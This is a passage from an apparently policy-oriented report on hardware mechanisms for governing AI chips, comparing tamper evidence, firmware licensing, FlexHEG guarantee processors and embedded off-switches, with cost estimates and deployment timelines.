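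Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious danger from states, because a hidden weakness added during design or manufacture would be present in every chip. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification features built into chips. Countries might want to help design the hardware that will monitor them, which would give them a chance to weaken it. Inspectors could scan finished chips and compare them with the published design, but doing this reliably is still a research problem.

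### Evidence of tampering

Designers can try to prevent tampering, make the chip react to it, or make sure that someone finds out afterwards.

| Approach | How it works | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper resistance | Makes the attack slow, expensive or likely to ruin the chip | The attack costing more than the owner would gain |
| Tamper response | Detects the attack and erases keys or disables the chip | Acting before the attacker can stop it |
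| Tamper evidence | Leaves a lasting sign, such as a broken seal | Someone examining the chip |
| Inspection | Checks seals, chips and records in person | Access to the site, and consequences for violations |

Ansari argues that protection against states should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. The agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and uses inspections, remote surveillance and environmental samples to detect diversion, but it doesn't make theft impossible. The same approach to AI chips would aim to ensure that a country that attacked its own accelerators left evidence for inspectors. Against companies and criminal groups, Ansari would also want chips to resist tampering strongly enough that cheating costs more than compliance.

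The sums favour this approach when a violation needs many altered chips. Suppose an operator has 10,000 accelerators, inspectors choose 300 at random, and they always recognise tampering when they see it:

| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |

An operator that wanted to conceal a large training run would have to falsify the meters on a large share of its chips, and would almost certainly fail the inspection. Even if inspectors recognised only half the altered chips they examined, they would have a 78% chance of catching an operator that had altered 100 chips. They would have little chance of finding a single bridge between two groups of chips, or a single accelerator whose key someone had copied. They would also have to treat any chip the operator couldn't produce as altered, because the operator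 could otherwise hide the chips it had opened and claim to have lost them.

Tamper evidence is also closer to ready. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to data centres within one to three years, though they note that attackers have reportedly defeated some older seals. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which could expose an owner who had evaded the chip's checks.

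The nuclear comparison has gaps, some of which Ansari acknowledges. Nuclear material is radioactive, so border guards can detect it, whereas a crate of accelerators looks like other electronics. The IAEA also works with the consent of the countries it inspects. Above all, a broken seal is useful only if someone sees it, and a regulator won't see one on a smuggled chip in an undeclared building. Smuggled chips are the main target of offline licensing.

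### Owners who break the rules openly

Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would have a separate secure processor monitor and restrict an accelerator. In some cases, these proposals require more than tamper evidence. Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for verifying what a country has done, because a country cheating in secret wants to avoid detection and can be deterred by the risk of leaving a broken seal.

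Seals don't restrain a country that has decided to leave a treaty. North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors in December 2002, then announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. The safeguards gave other countries a clear warning but couldn't stop the weapons programme. Petrie and Aarne argue that a promise about future use can survive such a decision only if the hardware permanently disables the accelerator before the owner can bypass the controls.

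A chip is much harder to secure when its owner is the adversary. A state acting openly could assign thousands of experts to defeating the chip's protections, buy whatever equipment they needed and ruin many chips while learning. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best protective enclosures available today. There is no good public estimate of the cost per chip, which could determine whether such an attack is worthwhile. A state that needed a month and a specialist laboratory for each accelerator would recover very little computing power, while one that could process 1,000 a day would soon have a usable cluster.

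Petrie and Aarne also accept imperfect security. They want to make circumvention not worthwhile for most owners in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that still made cheating less worthwhile. This precedent is awkward because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after signing.

Ansari and the FlexHEG proposals therefore disagree less about how secure chips can be than about what they should be required to do. Tamper evidence can support metering and other checks on declared chips as long as inspectors have access, but not a licence or an off-switch that must work after the owner has shut the inspectors out. This is a problem for Ansari's own framework, which counts hardware off-switches among the core mechanisms for a treaty but proposes a security standard that relies on later inspection.

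## Adding enforcement by firmware, companion processor or new silicon

To enforce a licence or a limit, a chip needs a trustworthy meter and a way to stop work, and Caliptra has neither. Designers could add them by writing new firmware for the accelerator, placing a separate security processor between the accelerator and the network, or building new circuits into future chips.

| Route | What changes | What Caliptra contributes | What becomes possible | Main weakness |
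|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The accelerator's management firmware counts work and halts the chip | Proof of which firmware is running and, in subsystem mode, a block on unapproved versions | Licensing, rough metering | Defeating one firmware check removes every control |
| Companion processor | A guarantee processor handles all data entering and leaving the accelerator | A possible design for the processor's secure core | Metering, licensing, limits on which chips work together | Unknown cost, and an owner might separate the two parts |
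| New silicon | Circuits inside the accelerator work only with permission | The chip's identity | Licensing, and metering if the design includes a protected counter | Years of delay, and nobody can patch a flaw in the circuits |

### Which accelerators contain Caliptra

The starting point for adding enforcement depends on the security hardware a chip already has. After Caliptra's launch in 2022, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in all computing, networking and storage chips supplied to their data centres, based on conversations with a few engineers. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* describes cloud companies as increasingly adopting the design. CHIPS Alliance (2026), a programme of conference talks related to Caliptra and a companion project, lists speakers from AMD, Google, Intel,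 Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia.

A company may work on Caliptra without selling an accelerator that contains it, and none of these sources names such an accelerator. A regulator would therefore have to ask each manufacturer whether a given model has Caliptra, and which version. A chip from Axiado does contain Caliptra, but that chip manages and protects servers.

CHIPS Alliance dates version 1.0 of Caliptra to February 2024, when Nvidia had already been selling the H100 for more than a year. The H100 uses a different component, which Nvidia calls a CEC device, to check its firmware. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change to an Nvidia chip takes three years from design to rollout. At that pace, a chip whose design began with the finished version 1.0 would appear in 2027, and one that began with version 2.0 would appear in 2028. The companies that helped develop Caliptra may have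 moved faster by using early versions.

A chip sold with version 1.x can't gain subsystem mode through an update, because the subsystem includes extra circuits. The manufacturer's own hardware would still have to block unapproved firmware.

### Firmware that counts and halts

Accelerators already contain small processors that could run a licensing program. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 of them on each GPU. One group, the GPU System Processor, can access every part of the chip, including the circuits that control its memory. Firmware running on it might be able to read the usage counters and halt a job, and an attacker would find it hard to alter signals that never leave the chip.

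Petrie's licensing loop would run in this management firmware, and the root of trust would keep altered versions from running. On a chip with Caliptra's subsystem, the loop could run on the subsystem's control processor, the MCU. CHIPS Alliance's operating system for the MCU isolates programs from its kernel, so a bug in one program would be less likely to corrupt the licence count. The manufacturer would still have to connect the MCU to the accelerator's counters and to something that can stop the work.

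Firmware licences could also enforce rules about the kind of work a chip does. Petrie and Aarne suggest issuing the next licence only after auditors receive evidence that earlier work followed the rules. With one-week licences, for example, an operator would run its jobs in a confidential-computing environment and submit the signed record at the end of each week.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. In the best case, the scheme could reach new and previously sold chips within 12 months. The manufacturer would have to take part, because the chips accept only firmware it has signed.

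Those 12 months ended in spring 2025. A year later, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as having no working prototype. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitors chips but has no kill switch. The estimate may still be right, because it covers only the engineering and not the time a company takes to decide to start. Manufacturers have had little reason to do so, and even the Chip Security Act would require them only to make diversion detectable, not to disable diverted chips.

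The main technical weakness is that enforcement depends entirely on the check at start-up. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack, voltage glitching. The attacker loads altered firmware, then disturbs the chip's power supply just as the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check several times. If the root of trust recorded the altered firmware's hash before the glitch, an attestation report might still expose the attack, but with an offline licence, no outside party reads the reports.

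### Updating chips already sold

Of the three routes, only a firmware update could put a usage limit inside an existing accelerator without new hardware. New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed and older versions blocked. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments order owners to install the update, or favour owners who have installed it when those owners apply to buy more chips. A manufacturer could also make the warranty depend on installing the update.

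These incentives work on companies that expect to buy more chips or need repairs. A smuggler can keep using the old firmware, which has a valid signature and no expiry date. The update would therefore do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers have already taken to China. It would work better for chips sold after the change, because they would ship with the restriction in place.

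### A guarantee processor between chip and network

In FlexHEG proposals, a separate guarantee processor handles enforcement. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) places it between each accelerator and the outside world. Instructions and data pass through an interlock, where the guarantee processor can read, encrypt or block them. A sealed enclosure holds the guarantee processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory.

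With this arrangement, a verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator. Even if the accelerator's counters were wrong, the guarantee processor would still track its inputs, outputs and elapsed time. The guarantee processor could also stop a training run when the chips' combined count of operations reached a limit.

However, the guarantee processor can't directly observe the arithmetic inside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne propose that the accelerator or its host declare each calculation and that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of them. They would like the guarantee processor to be as powerful as one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, or about 0.5% as powerful as the whole chip.

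The guarantee processors could also control which accelerators work together. In simplified form, Petrie and Aarne's procedure for forming a cluster is:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the accelerators it will send data to. It can use a stored list or ask an outside authority, which may refuse.
3. It creates a random key for encrypting its outgoing data.
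4. It sends that key to each approved recipient, encrypted so that only the recipient can read it.
5. The recipients use the key to decrypt the data that follows.

An accelerator outside the group receives only unreadable data. If an outside authority approves the connections in step 2, it can count every accelerator in the declared cluster, not just each chip's direct partners.

To save time, each sender uses the same key for all its recipients. An attacker who broke into one guarantee processor could therefore read data from every accelerator that sends to it, and could forge messages from those accelerators to others.

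### Caliptra as a starting point

Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers recommend basing the guarantee processor on an open-source root of trust such as Caliptra or OpenTitan. Countries that don't trust one another could then inspect the design. Caliptra would cover only part of what Petrie and Aarne say the processor needs:

| Requirement | Does Caliptra supply it? |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and protection against old firmware | Yes |
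| Signature checks that resist quantum computers | Yes |
| Secure random numbers | Yes |
| Access to the data path | No |
| Encryption at 800 gigabits a second or more | No |
| Enough computing power to repeat samples of the work | No |
| A trusted clock | No |
| Storage for months of logs | No |

At 800 gigabits a second, enough data arrives to fill Caliptra's 128-kibibyte mailbox every 1.3 microseconds, so other circuits would have to handle the traffic. Caliptra could still start the guarantee processor, prove its identity and check that the right parties had signed a change to the rules.

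Engineers from Marvell and Altera are helping to design a way for Caliptra to send encryption keys directly to other circuits in the same chip, including those that protect network, PCIe and memory traffic. Caliptra could then withhold the keys for a connection, while fast, dedicated circuits did the encrypting. CHIPS Alliance scheduled an October 2026 update on version 1.0 of the design.

### The cost of handling all the traffic

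The closer the interlock is to the accelerator's arithmetic circuits, the more it can observe and the faster it has to work. Petrie and Aarne estimated the cost of encrypting each of the H100's main connections, assuming about 75 operations per byte:

> share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second)

| Connection | Traffic | Estimated cost of encryption |
|---|---|---|
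| PCIe, to the host computer and wider network | 128 GB a second | 0.5% |
| NVLink, to other GPUs | 900 GB a second | 3% |
| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 GB a second | 11% |

Petrie and Aarne also guess that AI developers might accept 1–2% extra cost in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% if political leaders strongly support the scheme. By those estimates, a regulation could justify encrypting NVLink but not memory. Dedicated circuits might lower the cost of encryption, and Blackwell GPUs can already encrypt NVLink.

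These rough estimates cover only encryption. A guarantee processor would also have to buffer data, examine it and decide whether to release it, which would take more circuitry and might delay the accelerators. In April 2026, Ansari found that the published literature had not addressed how much handling all of a chip's traffic this way would reduce performance. Until someone builds an interlock and tests it at full speed, nobody can say whether FlexHEG would slow training by 1% or by 20%.

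Petrie and Aarne describe a less demanding fallback that checks only some of the traffic. The sender attaches a signature to every block of data, but only a secret, random selection of the signatures is real. The recipient knows which ones to expect and checks some of them. The recipient would probably catch an attacker who changed many blocks but might miss a small change. The data would also no longer be confidential.

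### The enclosure

The enclosure stops an owner from simply disconnecting the guarantee processor. In one design, a fine mesh of wire runs through the enclosure's walls, and cutting or drilling into the mesh changes its electrical properties. Sensors detect the change, and a battery keeps them working when the main power is off. Petrie and Aarne consider three ways to disable the accelerator in time: discharging a capacitor into the chip, permanently setting thousands of tiny fuses inside it, or igniting a small amount of heat-producing material on its surface.

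Manufacturers have long sold enclosures of this sort for small cryptographic processors, but AI accelerators produce far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for one Nvidia B200. Petrie and colleagues calculated that heat from a 700-watt chip could escape through two centimetres of solid copper if the chip ran about 42°C hotter than the outside surface. That temperature difference is probably tolerable, but hotter chips would need thinner walls or a liquid-cooling loop through the enclosure.

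Maintenance is another problem. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, in which 16,000 H100s suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, many of them from hardware faults. If each enclosure holds one accelerator, staff can replace the whole unit. Larger enclosures are easier to design, but they leave working chips sealed in with broken ones, and an attacker who opens one gains several accelerators. False alarms would be expensive too. If one sensor system in 1,000 went off by mistake each year, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 of them annually. (That rate is only illustrative.)

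### Fitting a guarantee processor to existing servers

An operator might be able to add a guarantee processor to existing servers by replacing a part. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network interface controller, the card that connects accelerators to the data-centre network. Modern versions have programmable processors and built-in encryption, and some cloud companies already install their own. A guarantee processor on the card could monitor and block traffic between racks. However, the accelerators in an Nvidia NVL72 rack exchange data over NVLink, which doesn't pass through the card, so up to 72 GPUs could work together outside its control.

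Replacing the server's management module would be less disruptive, because the module is already a plug-in part with access to readings such as power use. Axiado's Caliptra-based chip does a similar job. But the module isn't on the data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings, and it couldn't block traffic as an interlock can.

An operator can remove any part that it can add. Petrie and colleagues mention pairing each accelerator with a specific guarantee processor so that neither works without the other. Accelerators already on the market lack that pairing, so a retrofitted processor would depend on its enclosure and on inspectors to check that it is still in place. Retrofitting would suit declared data centres under a treaty better than chips in unknown locations.

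### Prototypes so far

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all of FlexHEG's security requirements. A memo from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set a target of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given a coordinated research programme.

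In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an existing prototype that takes detailed power readings from outside the chip. The readings could help a verifier recognise some kinds of workload, but they don't let the prototype control the data path. A year later, Ansari rated FlexHEG "requires R&D". Scher and Thiergart had estimated in November 2024 that one version of FlexHEG could probably be ready to retrofit within two years. Like Petrie's estimate for firmware, their estimate assumed that someone would do the work.

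*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues that chip companies are unlikely to develop the technology alone because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. It proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to give industry a mature prototype tested in realistic conditions. Industry would still have to turn the prototype into a product.

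### Thousands of switches inside the chip

New silicon allows the strongest link between permission and computing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator. Each block has its own random-number generator, allowance and copy of the regulator's public key, and controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work.

For example, a block might direct data to the left or right according to the first bit of its address. The block does this while it has a valid licence. When its allowance runs out, it stops, and calculations that depend on it fail. An owner who defeated one block would gain almost nothing, because to use the chip they would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

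The blocks would take up very little space. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate, the paper rounds the total to 40,000 transistors for each block:

> 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors
>
> 400 million ÷ 80 billion transistors in an H100 = 0.5%

Caliptra could help with a gap in the main design, though these checks don't require it. The blocks hold no secret keys, which protects them from key theft but also means a block can't prove which chip it is in. The owner of a licensed chip could send the regulator random numbers from a smuggled chip and pass the licences on to that chip. If Caliptra signed each set of numbers with the chip's identity key, and approved firmware had collected them, the regulator could tell which chip had made the request.

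### A small area, but a large redesign

The 0.5% figure measures chip area, not the work needed to redesign the chip. Unlike a root of trust, which can sit in one corner, the security blocks have to sit among the circuits they control. If any useful route through the chip avoided them, an owner could rewrite a program to use only that route. The designer would have to place several blocks on every important route, and an auditor would have to check the finished layout.

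The blocks could also slow the chip. At 1.7 GHz, a signal has about 0.6 billionths of a second to get through each stage of a calculation. If a block makes one stage too slow, the designer has to rearrange the circuit or lower the clock speed. Lowering it to 1.65 GHz would reduce performance by 3%, six times the share of transistors that the blocks use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends placing blocks where signals have time to spare, but those may not be the best places for controlling the chip.

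Engineers would have to verify that the blocks never interrupt authorised work, including when the chip saves power or recovers from an error. The paper also recommends putting several kinds of block in each chip, so that one cryptographic flaw doesn't unlock everything. Each kind would need its own design and tests. Caliptra gives some idea of the effort. It takes up only about a quarter of a square millimetre, yet more than two years after version 1.0, CHIPS Alliance was still describing expanded tests of its individual parts for version 2.2.

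Manufacturing defects matter as well. If one block in a million were faulty, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a faulty one. If one in 100,000 were faulty, almost 10% would. (These rates are also illustrative.) A manufacturer might switch off the area around a faulty block, as chip companies already do with other faulty parts, but the chip would lose some performance. If the manufacturer instead let the chip ignore faulty blocks, attackers might use the same bypass on working ones.

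According to the paper, a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work, though ordinary chip-testing methods should reduce the risk. A flaw that testing missed would be expensive because the circuits are permanent. If someone destroyed every copy of the regulator's private keys, all the chips would eventually stop.

Issuing the licences would also be a large job. The paper assumes a million chips and two licences per block each day. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the regulator would have to produce 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. Each request would contain 160 kilobytes of random numbers, which could worry the operator of an isolated data centre, because encrypted stolen data can also look random.

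A manufacturer could start with a simpler design, such as one protected counter and one circuit that stops the data path when the counter reaches its limit. Petrie and Aarne also consider building a guarantee processor into the accelerator itself, which would prevent smugglers from diverting accelerators before the factory adds the processor. Either design would be easier to test than thousands of blocks, but an attacker would have fewer circuits to defeat.

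### How long the new hardware would take

Time estimates for new silicon have to cover designing and manufacturing the chips, then waiting for them to outnumber the old ones. In 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated 18 months to four years for development and another four years for sufficiently wide deployment. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated one to four years for the first stage and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the second.

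Rapid growth in the stock of chips shortens the second stage. Petrie and Aarne used data from Epoch AI showing that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. After three years at that rate, the total would be 12 times as large, and chips from before the change would supply 8% of it. If growth slowed, the older chips' share would fall more slowly.

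| Route | Estimated time | If work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware (Petrie) | About 1 year, at best | Early 2028 |
| Firmware or retrofitted FlexHEG, if integration proves easy (Petrie and Aarne) | 2–4 years | 2029 to 2031 |
| New silicon, including replacement of old chips (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| New silicon, including replacement of old chips (Aarne, Fist and Withers) | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |

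The later estimate for new silicon is more optimistic, mainly at the lower end. But Petrie or Aarne helped write every estimate in the table, so the similarities between them are weak evidence that they are right. Most of the range for new silicon falls near or after 2032. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, chip manufacturing may by that year be too dispersed for a few governments to impose such features.

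The routes can be combined. Petrie would introduce firmware licences first and keep the same licence format when more secure chips arrived, so regulators would not need a second system. Ansari similarly suggests adapting existing counters for domestic regulation while engineers develop enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

Old chips will still work after new ones dominate. They may be too few to train the most advanced models, but they could still be used to exceed a legal compute threshold, which stays fixed as the stock of chips grows. Ten thousand H100s without these controls could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, so regulators would need location checks and inspections for older chips long after the first chips with built-in limits went on sale.
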